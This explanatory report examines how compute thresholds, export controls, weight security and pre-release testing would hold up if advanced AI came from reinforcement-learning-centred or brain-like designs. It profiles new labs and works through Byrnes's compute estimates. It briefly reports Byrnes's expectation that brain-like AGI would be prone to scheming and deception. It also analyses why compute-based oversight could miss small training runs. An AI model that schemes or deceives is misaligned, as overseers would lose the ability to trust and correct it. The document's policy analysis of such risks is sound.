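# AI governance if advanced AI comes from brain-like or reinforcement-learning-centred designs

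## What do current governance proposals assume about how AI is built?

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and technical safeguards that governments and developers use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of the measures for the most capable systems date from 2023 or later and were designed with large language models in mind. These are programs that learn to predict text from a vast amount of human writing and can then apply what they have learned to many tasks. Some researchers want to build advanced AI differently. One group wants agents that learn mainly by trial and error, with few or no human examples. Another wants learning algorithms modelled on the brain. A rule that works for language models could fail for one of these designs and still work for the other.

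Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that nearly every major regulation of advanced AI, in force or in draft, assumed that developers make AI more capable chiefly by training bigger models on more data. He was worried about a fairly modest change, the shift towards language models that reason at length before they answer. A shift to brain-like or reinforcement-learning-centred designs would be a larger change.

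### How a language model is made

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) divides AI development into pretraining, post-training and deployment. Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model starts as a neural network with random weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The developer feeds it text, the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely next time. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Caputo put the figure for leading models at around 15 trillion in early 2025 and cited an estimate of 300 trillion for the world's whole stock of text. The network learns grammar, chemistry and manners without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the next token.

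Pretraining is also fairly predictable. Prediction error falls steadily as developers add data and compute (calculation, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP), so companies and regulators can get a rough idea of a model's abilities before training begins.

A freshly pretrained network continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline them. Post-training teaches it to do both, partly through examples of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. In RL, the system tries something and receives a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system towards whatever scored well. In the classic version, the reward reflects the preferences of human raters. The developer then stops training and releases the model, either by opening it to users or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

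The dominant frontier design in 2026 is a hybrid that keeps all of these stages but applies much more reinforcement learning (RL) to the pretrained language model. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so the reward no longer has to depend on human judgement. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a chart, which Forethought reproduces, showing that scores on a hard mathematics test rose with the compute spent on RL and with the compute spent on answering each problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same shift across the industry, with improvements since January 2025 coming increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

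A hybrid can drift far from its human starting point. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. Its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker.

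### Learning without human examples

An RL-centred design leaves out most or all of the human starting material. The agent gains its abilities mainly from its own experience in a training environment, which is the simulation, task set or real setting where it acts and receives scores. The standard example is AlphaZero, which learned to play chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with the rules of each game but no human games to study (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

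The program uses a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first. To choose a move, the program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet visited much, and counts how often it tried each move from the current position. These counts give a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the outcome z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

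The finished games become the training data. An algorithm adjusts the weights, written θ, to make the following quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The logarithmic term penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search produced, and the last term penalises large weights, with c setting how strongly. The improved network then guides the search in the next games, so the search finds better moves, which provide better training data. Forethought, writing about AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, calls the two halves of this cycle amplification and distillation. Amplification uses search to turn a quick, weak player into a slow, stronger one, and distillation trains the quick player to match the stronger one's judgement.

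AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. At the end of training, it played 100 games against Stockfish without losing any, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also discovered on its own the openings that human players use most. *Learning to Play* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong.

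"General" here describes the method. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so skill at chess did not carry over to Go. The four hours also depended on a lot of hardware. The team used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games for the network to learn from, and only 64, of a newer type, to train it.

Board games also have exact rules and an undisputed score. Silver and Sutton, leading advocates of learning from experience, accept that agents of this kind never moved from closed simulations to open-ended reality. They propose four changes to make that possible. Agents would learn over long streams of experience, possibly years, whereas a chatbot typically carries little from one conversation to the next. They would act directly on computers and instruments as well as through dialogue. They would reason in whatever internal form worked best, which Silver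 and Sutton think is unlikely to be human language. Their rewards would come from measured effects in the world. For instance, a health assistant might be rewarded based on a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, whereas a present-day model is rewarded based on an expert's opinion of its advice.

People would still influence this process through the reward function, the rule that scores the agent's behaviour. Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network as the reward function. It would combine signals from the environment according to the user's stated goal, and be adjusted over time according to how satisfied the user is. A small amount of human data would thus guide a large amount of autonomous learning. In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver said AI should learn like a baby exploring its world rather than a student cramming for an exam. The proposal is a research programme,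 and AlphaZero's results in three board games are not evidence that it will work in a hospital or a laboratory.

### Learning the way a brain might

A brain-like design is a system built on the learning principles of the brain, not a copy of a particular person's brain. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked out a detailed version in his essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI with a human-like general ability to figure things out. He argues that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software. A model-based learner builds an internal picture of how the world works and uses it to predict the results of an action before taking it.

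Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains Byrnes's theory for lay readers. The theory divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, does little of use at first and acquires nearly everything it knows during life. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds mostly fixed rules that came from evolution. It issues rewards for food and warmth, and also for play, exploration and company. Squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning machinery, and on this account they turn out so differently largely because their steering subsystems reward different things.

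People feel shame when they blunder in front of a colleague they admire, yet no circuit fixed before birth can contain the concept of a colleague. To explain this, Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict from activity in the learning subsystem how the steering subsystem is about to react. Once they predict this well, a learned concept can trigger an innate response.

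The evidence for the theory is suggestive. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which is roughly where, according to the theory, evolution stores its detailed instructions. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, which fits the idea of many separate teaching signals. Asterisk is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details".

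For governance, the neuroscience matters less than the machine engineers would build from it. That machine would have a general learning algorithm that starts nearly blank and a set of built-in rewards. Programmers would supply both, as evolution did for animals. The machine would also keep learning during use, so its weights and abilities would keep changing. Brain-like designs overlap with reinforcement-learning designs such as AlphaZero, since reward drives both. But AlphaZero learned only from the results of games, and its training ended, whereas a brain-like system would have many built-in reward signals and no natural point at which learning stops. It might also read a great deal of human writing, as people do, without having begun by imitating it.

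### Five measures

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. As Caputo explains, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Weight security means preventing outsiders from stealing a model's weights and insiders from leaking them. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without having paid to train it.

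Data provenance is a record of where training data came from, who made it and on what terms the developer used it. Such records matter partly because, as Physics World notes, developers scraped most of the data from the internet without the knowledge or consent of its creators.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that its developer judges harmful. Developers also use other safeguards. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes defence in depth, a strategy that combines safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring.

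Pre-release evaluation means testing a finished model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before users get access to it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and address the risks they find.

### The six facts underneath

Training a language model is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments can track spending on that scale through chip orders and electricity use. The expense also gives thieves a reason to steal a model's weights, since they avoid paying for training.

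Few organisations can afford to build advanced AI. This doesn't follow from high cost alone, since hundreds of firms or governments may be able to afford an expensive technology. Caputo thinks European regulators have implicitly counted on there being only a handful of leading companies, which they can monitor individually while leaving everyone else largely alone.

Current proposals assume that the training data is human-made. A book or web page has an author, a date and perhaps a licence, which a provenance record can list. Good text is also scarce enough to fight over. Forethought cites court documents according to which Meta's Llama 3 team turned to LibGen, a pirate library of copyrighted books, because it could not match GPT-4 without those books.

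Current proposals assume that a model's weights are fixed at release. If so, the model that evaluators tested is the one people use, and a stolen copy of the weights contains everything the model has learned. Compute thresholds, as Forethought observes, regulate dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses, so they depend on the model staying the same after release.

A language model receives requests and gives answers in human language, and today's reasoning models also do much of their intermediate work in words. Refusal training assumes that the model receives requests and can recognise harmful ones. Evaluators can question the model and read its answers.

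Finally, a model has its largest effects on the world after developers release it, so a check at release comes in time. This fact is the least secure of the six even for hybrid designs, because a developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Forethought mentions suggestions that OpenAI trained its o3 model with the help of many runs of o1.

| Fact about language models | Hybrid design | RL-centred design | Brain-like design |
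|---|---|---|---|
| Training is very expensive | Holds | Unknown | Unknown |
| Few organisations can pay for it | Holds | Unknown | Unknown |
| The data is human-made | Holds for pretraining, fails for much of the later RL | Fails | Unknown |
| The weights are fixed at release | Holds | Unknown | Fails |
| The system works through human language | Holds | Fails | Unknown |
| Release comes before it matters most | Holds, less firmly than the rest | Unknown | Unknown |

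"Unknown" means that the evidence doesn't settle whether an assumption holds, not that the assumption fails. Cost is unknown because AlphaZero's chip count is a poor guide to the price of an agent that could run a business, and estimates of the compute a brain-like system would need differ too widely to settle the matter. In the brain-like column, data is unknown because such a system might spend much of its training on human books and conversation. Language is unknown there because people think partly in words, while their innate rewards operate without them. An RL-centred agent might learn to talk too, but only as one tool among others, and AlphaZero never needed to.

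The entry for fixed weights in the RL-centred column is "unknown" for a different reason, which is that RL-centred agents may or may not keep updating their weights after release. AlphaZero had finished training when it played its matches against Stockfish. Silver and Sutton want agents that adapt throughout their lives, but they count both updating the weights and responding to feedback held in the agent's working context as adaptation. An agent that adapted only in the second way would change its behaviour from month to month while its weights stayed as they were at release. When an agent starts to affect the world also depends on how it learns. One that learns inside a simulator can affect little outside it before its developer releases it, whereas one that learns by acting in the world has effects there from the first day of training.

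## Is anyone building such systems, and could they overtake language models?

Several groups set out in 2025 and 2026 to build advanced AI in ways other than making language models bigger. Most are what journalists call neolabs, young companies that do research before they have anything to sell, often led by former staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Only a few are working on an RL-centred or brain-like design in the strict sense. The rest are still looking for a more efficient way of learning.

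### Who is trying

Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, is the clearest case of an RL-centred project. David Silver, who co-wrote both the AlphaZero paper and *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, founded it after leaving Google DeepMind. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, at a valuation of $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as the largest seed investment in European history. Silver thinks that reliance on human knowledge holds language models back. He aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*.

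Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that by September 2026 six senior recruits had joined David Silver, and Ineffable had chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing. Three of the six, including Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a 2019 program that beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II. StarCraft is messier than chess, but it also has an undisputed score.

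Richard Sutton, Silver's co-author on the experience paper, has started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that invests in neolabs, sets out their "big world hypothesis" on a podcast page titled *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant revision. On this view, freezing a model's weights at release is a defect. The best-known obstacle to continued learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites old knowledge as it learns something new. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he developed with colleagues. He is describing his own method on an investor's website, so the claim needs a demonstration in a large and useful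 system.

The Astera Institute, a research organisation, is pursuing a brain-like design. Its co-founder, McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, put its commitment at over $1 billion over the next decade. George, who leads the effort, came from Google DeepMind. At an earlier company, Vicarious, he built software that solved text CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, and McCaleb says it needed about as few examples as a person would. George's team at Astera will work on how an agent adapts to a changing environment, works out which of its actions earned a rare reward, and organises its memory. The neuroscientist Doris Tsao leads a parallel programme on how the brain produces perception and thought. McCaleb hopes each group will give the other questions and ideas, and he intends Astera to share its work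 openly.

McCaleb also gives safety as a reason for changing the design. He writes that nobody can reliably explain current models' decisions or keep their goals in line with human values when circumstances change. He expects biological principles to yield systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive", though he does not explain how. Humans harm one another, so thinking like a human would not guarantee that a system is safe. Byrnes, whose theory of the brain has a good deal in common with Astera's programme, expects brain-like AGI to be far more prone to scheming and deception than language models are. In a reply to George, he argued that the safety of brain-like AGI needs planning well ahead. He has also noticed that people looking for a successor to the language model tend to describe their work with words like "controllability" and "robustness", and he thinks they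 are sincere but mistaken.

Flapping Airplanes fits neither family neatly. Brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded it with Aidan Smith in San Francisco in late 2025. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October, at a valuation of $6 billion, and still has no product. The company estimates that humans learn from 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than current models need. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that, to close this gap, the company is considering new loss functions (quantities, like AlphaZero's *l*, that training reduces) and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights in small steps.

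The company's other work is more conventional. It is writing its own software for Nvidia's graphics chips so that they spend less time idle. According to UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*, the founders claim that one program can train a model, run it and play video games at once. Asher Spector told Bloomberg that an extra 10 per cent from each chip would be very valuable. It would be just as valuable to a company running ordinary language models. The start-up plans to sell its technology to other AI companies, so it could succeed commercially without displacing language models.

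Core Automation is similarly hard to classify. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded the company because, he says, OpenAI no longer prioritised this kind of basic research. He wants models that learn continually and need 100 times less data. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes a search for learning algorithms beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, which would make the result different from every design the industry uses now. The company raised $100 million in its first round at a valuation of $1 billion, according to *Core Automation*, a profile by the market-research firm Sacra. In August 2026 it was seeking up to $500 million more, according to a filing with the US securities regulator reported by Axios (2026).

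Other efforts are smaller or less settled. In May, Thomas Reardon, who helped create Internet Explorer, was reportedly raising about $500 million for Flourish, which aims to build brain-inspired AI that uses less energy. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March. Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs has $50 million to build systems that adapt efficiently to each task.

The headline sums look similar but describe different kinds of funding. Ineffable and Flapping Airplanes have already raised their money, Core Automation was still seeking most of its own when it filed, and Astera's pledge averages a little over $100 million a year. At the current cost of developing a leading system, $1 billion would pay for only a few attempts. These groups are unlikely to win by spending, so they need a method that needs fewer resources. A high valuation is not a sign that they have found one, because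 investors will pay a lot for a small chance of an enormous return. They quadrupled the price of Flapping Airplanes in nine months without seeing a product. The money is therefore very poor evidence that these efforts are working, though it is good evidence that able people are making a serious attempt.

### Why a new design might win

Silver and Sutton's case, published in April 2025, rests on the limits of human data. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the high-quality human data that could make a strong model stronger. More fundamentally, they argue that even an endless supply would lack new theorems and technologies, which lie beyond what people understand, so nobody has written them down for a model to imitate.

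Imitation may also pass on mistakes. Silver and Sutton imagine a model trained on the expert reasoning of 300 years ago, which would think about physics in Newton's terms. Physicists got past Newton by making predictions and finding that observations contradicted them. A machine that can't test its ideas against the world could remain limited to the opinions of the people it learned from. An agent that learns from experience can run such tests. It also produces new data for as long as it acts, and Silver and Sutton expect the amount of such data to eventually dwarf everything humans have written.

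This is a persuasive argument for adding experience, but a much weaker one for leaving out human data. Physicists study textbooks before they run experiments, and AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton cite as a success, started with proofs by human mathematicians. To justify a purely RL-centred design, Silver and Sutton would also need to show that starting with human data does lasting harm, for instance by fixing habits of thought that later experience cannot undo.

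Flapping Airplanes' estimate points to a different weakness of language models, their need for so much data. Dividing the 15 trillion tokens that Caputo gave for a leading model by 100,000 leaves 150 million, and dividing by a million leaves 15 million. That is a believable range for the number of words a person hears and reads while growing up. But the comparison overstates how efficiently a child learns, because it counts only words. It leaves out years of sight, sound and touch, as well as evolution, which shaped the brain before the child heard anything. The gap is surely real, but its size depends heavily on what one counts as data.

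Byrnes makes the most ambitious argument. The human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, consists of roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what these layers do. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory could be turned into a computer program that sees, talks, reasons and invents as people do. Existing simulations of the cortex fall far short of this, so he concludes that there is a learning algorithm nobody has yet discovered, and that human beings are proof it can reach general intelligence.

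Byrnes adds two reasons for thinking that the algorithm is fairly simple. First, the whole design of the brain has to fit into the genome, which is small. Second, evolution had little time between the ancestors that humans share with chimpanzees and the first people. People later invented farming, computers and rockets without any redesign of the brain, so it can't have contained special machinery for any of them. Byrnes infers that the brain relies on a compact general method. When people ask when such AGI might arrive, he tends to answer "probably 5 to 25 years".

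His further example is a group of deaf children in Nicaragua who, brought together without a shared language, created a new sign language with its own grammar. A language model that had never seen a sentence would not produce one. The contrast shows that children have some source of language besides imitation, but not that this source is an unknown algorithm. The children needed to communicate and were rewarded when they managed it, so trial-and-error learning with familiar kinds of networks might also create a language under similar pressure.

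The existence proof is sound, because brains are both physical and intelligent. The inference from "nobody understands the cortex" to "the cortex does something very different from current AI" is much more doubtful. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, also learns a general predictive model of whatever data it receives. If the cortex does roughly the same job by other means, engineers may already have the equivalent of Byrnes's learning subsystem and lack only the steering subsystem, with its innate rewards. The natural next step would then be to add parts to a language model rather than start again.

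The algorithm's simplicity is also open to dispute. The genome limits the length of the instructions, but short instructions can be extremely hard to guess. The brain also has much specialised structure outside the cortex, as Byrnes himself emphasises in his account of the hypothalamus and brainstem. His dates may be too early, since neuroscientists have failed to find the algorithm for decades and could take several more. The best reason to expect faster progress is that researchers can now run many experiments that each use roughly as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime, which earlier generations could not.

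### Why language models might stay ahead

One reply is that hybrid designs keep improving. Human data limits pretraining, but a pretrained model that then undergoes reinforcement learning can try solutions no person has written and keep those that pass a test, as AlphaProof did with a proof checker. Other tests could include the result of an experiment or whether a business makes money. A system first pretrained on internet text can therefore still get much of what Silver and Sutton want from experience.

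Hybrids have also been taking on longer tasks, including some that would take a skilled person hours. That weakens McCaleb's complaint that current systems cannot hold to a goal across a long and complicated sequence of actions. His complaint that they don't learn continually the way people do is harder to answer. Hooker argued in February 2026 that labs had stopped quadrupling the size of their models each year because of "saturation in the architecture" (Fortune, 2026). She may well be right about size, but recent improvements have come increasingly from other sources, so a limit on size has not yet stopped models from becoming more capable.

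Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, among them RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which mostly process text in order and carry a compact memory forward instead of repeatedly consulting everything that came before. They have roughly matched transformers without greatly exceeding them. One explanation is that the details of the network matter little and that progress comes from data and computing power, in which case a start-up with a clever design has poor prospects. But all these networks learn in much the same way, by adjusting their weights to predict human text. If that method is the bottleneck, swapping one network for another would not reveal it. This record is therefore a reason to doubt that a new architecture alone will overtake transformers, but it is much weaker evidence against Ineffable, which is changing what the system learns from, or against the more radical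 plans at Flapping Airplanes.

Byrnes addresses the objection that someone would already have found a much better method if one existed. He admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare where there is so much money to be made. Still, people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. An idea can be simple in hindsight and very hard to find. These examples show that his view is possible but do little to show that it is likely, since imagined breakthroughs that never existed far outnumber real ones that were overlooked.

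Even if a better design exists, a language model may be the one to find it. Core Automation's plan comes close to this. Tworek wants "the most automated AI lab in the world" and intends to start by automating the company's research. Byrnes doubts that language models will become more than useful tools, on a par with a search engine or a programming library. He adds that the question may not matter much, because people will have to deal with the new design whoever discovers it. It does matter for governance. If hybrids must become excellent researchers before a new design can appear, the companies that own the best hybrids will probably have it first, and governments will already have had to cope with very capable language models. Neither holds if a small team can find the design by studying brains.

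The two approaches could also merge. Developers could give a language model a lasting memory, let it update some of its weights during use and train it for long periods on its own experience. The resulting system would have most of the features that Silver and Sutton ask for, but it would still have started from human text. Even Tworek, who founded a rival laboratory, thinks that current architectures can improve further before they reach their limits.

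### What would tip the balance

The best evidence for an RL-centred design would be an agent that started with no human text and then did valuable work outside a simulator, on tasks with no predefined exact score. Another victory in a game, even a difficult one, would add little to what AlphaZero and AlphaStar have already shown. For a brain-like design, the equivalent would be a program that implements a theory of the cortex and does something people would pay for. A new architecture would need an advantage over transformers that grows with more data and computing power, because many ideas that improve small models help large ones less.

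The case for hybrids would be stronger if they improved at work that no automatic checker can grade, such as managing people or choosing a research question. Byrnes proposes testing whether a language model can write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. He doubts that one ever will, and a success would clearly prove him wrong. Failure would be less informative, since hardly any individual human could pass the test either. Signs that hybrids can learn steadily on the job for months without forgetting would be stronger evidence, because nearly all the new laboratories say continual learning is the missing ability.

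A lack of results is harder to interpret. Byrnes expects a brain-like design to look unimpressive for a long time, because it starts from nothing and will be compared with already capable language models, and then to go quickly from impressive to superhuman. He would therefore predict no striking results in 2026, but we would expect the same if the approach didn't work, so their absence doesn't support his view. The companies can't rely on this explanation as easily. They have told investors that their methods will need far less data or computing power, and a hundredfold saving, let alone a millionfold one, should be visible in small experiments well before anyone builds a general intelligence.

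## Would limits on computing power still work?

If one of these companies finds a method that needs a hundred times less computing power, a good deal of current AI policy will stop working. Governments chose to regulate computing power because it is unusually easy to control. A developer can work out in advance how much a training run will use by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned running time. Few companies make the chips, and few can afford them in the largest numbers. An algorithm is much harder to control because it is small enough to email.

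Policies can use compute in four ways. A threshold triggers duties such as reporting or testing, but the developer remains free to train. A cap would forbid training runs above a certain size, though no major government has adopted one. Governments can also monitor data centres. Besides its threshold for models, the revoked US executive order covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which are commonly used to train AI. Export controls limit who can buy the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-design tools to China since 2022.

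A brain-like design could make all of these measures fail at once. Thresholds and caps fail when a dangerous system needs less compute than the limit. Monitoring data centres fails when a developer can train the system in an ordinary office, and export controls fail when the buyer already has enough chips.

### The brain-like case in numbers

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that the design he expects could reach human level with a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for language models in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by outside estimates, so his guess comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

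A commenter on the essay estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. That much computation costs about $200,000, and the commenter expects the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years. At today's price, 2 × 10²² FLOP costs about $13,000.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers use for training. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that, so ten chips manage about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 2 × 10²² operations would take 58 days. At full speed, they would take 23 days. The price of $13,000 is based on close to full speed at about $2.40 per chip per hour. At 40 per cent, the price rises to about $33,000.

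The table sets these figures beside the thresholds. The lowest, 10²³ FLOP, is the European Commission's rough sign that a model counts as general-purpose.

| Amount of training compute | FLOP | Cost at $200,000 per 3 × 10²³ | Time on ten H100s at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | $13,000 | 58 days |
| EU sign of a general-purpose model | 10²³ | $67,000 | 290 days |
| A human lifetime (commenter's estimate) | 3 × 10²³ | $200,000 | 2.4 years |
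| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | $6.7 million | 79 years |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $13 million | 160 years |
| Revoked US order | 10²⁶ | $67 million | 790 years |

Byrnes's guess is a fifth of the lowest threshold and one five-thousandth of the highest. The commenter's figure would pass the lowest but is less than a thirtieth of 10²⁵ FLOP, where the heavier European duties begin. Regulators could lower the thresholds, but a limit of 10²² FLOP would cover any project with about $7,000 to spend on computing. A threshold is meant to identify a few developers who need attention, and one that low would include thousands of others.

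Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world will become able to train such a system from scratch. He thinks knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run would help governments only marginally. Export controls would do little better. Caputo describes a US rule from early 2025 that limited most countries to 50,000 advanced chips a year unless buyers met security requirements. The Trump administration later abandoned the rule, but even 50,000 chips would be enough for 5,000 projects of ten chips each.

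Compute would still limit how many of these systems an owner could run at once. Byrnes estimates that running one at human speed would take no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that rate, ten H100s could run about a hundred of them, and a cluster at the old US reporting threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP per second could run a million. A government that monitored large data centres would therefore know who could run a million artificial workers, even if it didn't know who could train one.

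Byrnes is not reassured by a similar argument, that large, responsible owners would always have smarter systems than small, careless ones. He argues that one or a few systems with the scientific ability of a great researcher might be enough to create a pandemic, and that the owners of larger clusters might not use them to protect anyone. This is a good reply where a single capable system could do the damage, but it is weaker for harms that grow with the number of systems, such as a long campaign of cyberattacks or the takeover of an industry. Large data centres would therefore still be worth monitoring, although a clean inspection would no longer show that nobody was training a dangerous system.

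### How much weight the estimate can bear

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes first considers the computing power needed to run a human-level system, treating the brain's own computation as an upper limit. He estimates that the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, carry 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second in total. A report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each signal. Byrnes chooses 1, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, runs at about that speed.

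He thinks the requirement is much lower, because a program can do the brain's calculations without simulating its cells. He compares this to emulators, programs that imitate old games consoles. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful emulator keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times faster, but rougher emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. In January 2023 he gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC could run a human-level system at human speed.

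Byrnes estimates the compute needed for training, as opposed to running, from the roughly 20 years a person takes to grow into a competent engineer. Training therefore takes about 20 times as much compute as a year of the adult's work. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is three times the figure derived from GPT-4 and still below every threshold. But one gaming card would need some 24 years to do it. Byrnes expects a training run to last a couple of weeks, which would require about 130 H100s. A single card could finish that quickly only if the brain's algorithm needs several hundred times less computation than his upper limit. Even 130 chips would be a small order for an AI company, so this changes his picture of who could train such a system less than it might seem.

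Memory is a more serious difficulty. A program that stored a value for every synapse would need something like 10 to 100 terabytes, while a gaming card holds a few tens of gigabytes. Byrnes replies that the brain stores much less information than its synapses could hold. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of facts found in a 2022 language model, which he thinks would compress to around 10 billion bits, and he scales this up to about 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. In June 2024 he admitted that this estimate looked doubtful, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man reputed to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes now prefers a limit of 100 gigabytes, which would not fit in one card's memory, but he stands by his original odds.

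Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-inspired AI, argues that training would need around 1,000 graphics chips because of memory requirements rather than speed. As Byrnes understands the objection, compressing memories saves space, but each use of them then takes more computation. Byrnes replies that GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly, seems to do about ten times more thinking per FLOP than the brain. This estimate treats one pass through GPT-3 as roughly equal to one human thought, which is a very loose comparison.

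If Cannell is right, the project needs more chips but not necessarily more FLOP, so a threshold based on FLOP would still not catch it. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach only a hundredth of the old US reporting threshold for data centres. Renting that cluster at $2.40 per chip per hour would cost about $58,000 a day, which is too much for hobbyists, but many companies, universities and governments could afford it.

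Other estimates are far higher. In early 2023, the median forecast from 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was that, five years after human-level AI first appeared, running it would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Twenty years of learning at that rate would take about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any of the thresholds. Byrnes speculates that the forecasters were imagining something like a greatly enlarged language model, in which case their figure is weak evidence of how much computing power a brain-like design would need.

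Byrnes is less sure why language models need so much more computing power to learn than brains do. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, suggested that the ratio of training compute to a year's running compute might be several hundred million for AI, compared with Byrnes's figure of 20. Combined with Byrnes's estimate of running compute, Karnofsky's ratio would put training at around 10³⁰ FLOP. One explanation is that humans evolved to stop learning far too early by the standards of machine learning, because nobody lives for a million years. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it is the main reason. His low estimate would hold only if the algorithm could learn as quickly as a child and run on as little computing power as a brain.

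Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who used the brain to forecast AI progress, pointed out that AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP in 2019. If roughly a lifetime's worth of computation were enough to transform the world, someone could plausibly have done it by then. Byrnes disagrees in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, on the premise that the brain uses a fundamentally different kind of learning algorithm. If so, nobody in 2019 knew which algorithm to run. This is a fair answer, but it makes the lifetime estimate depend on an algorithm nobody has seen.

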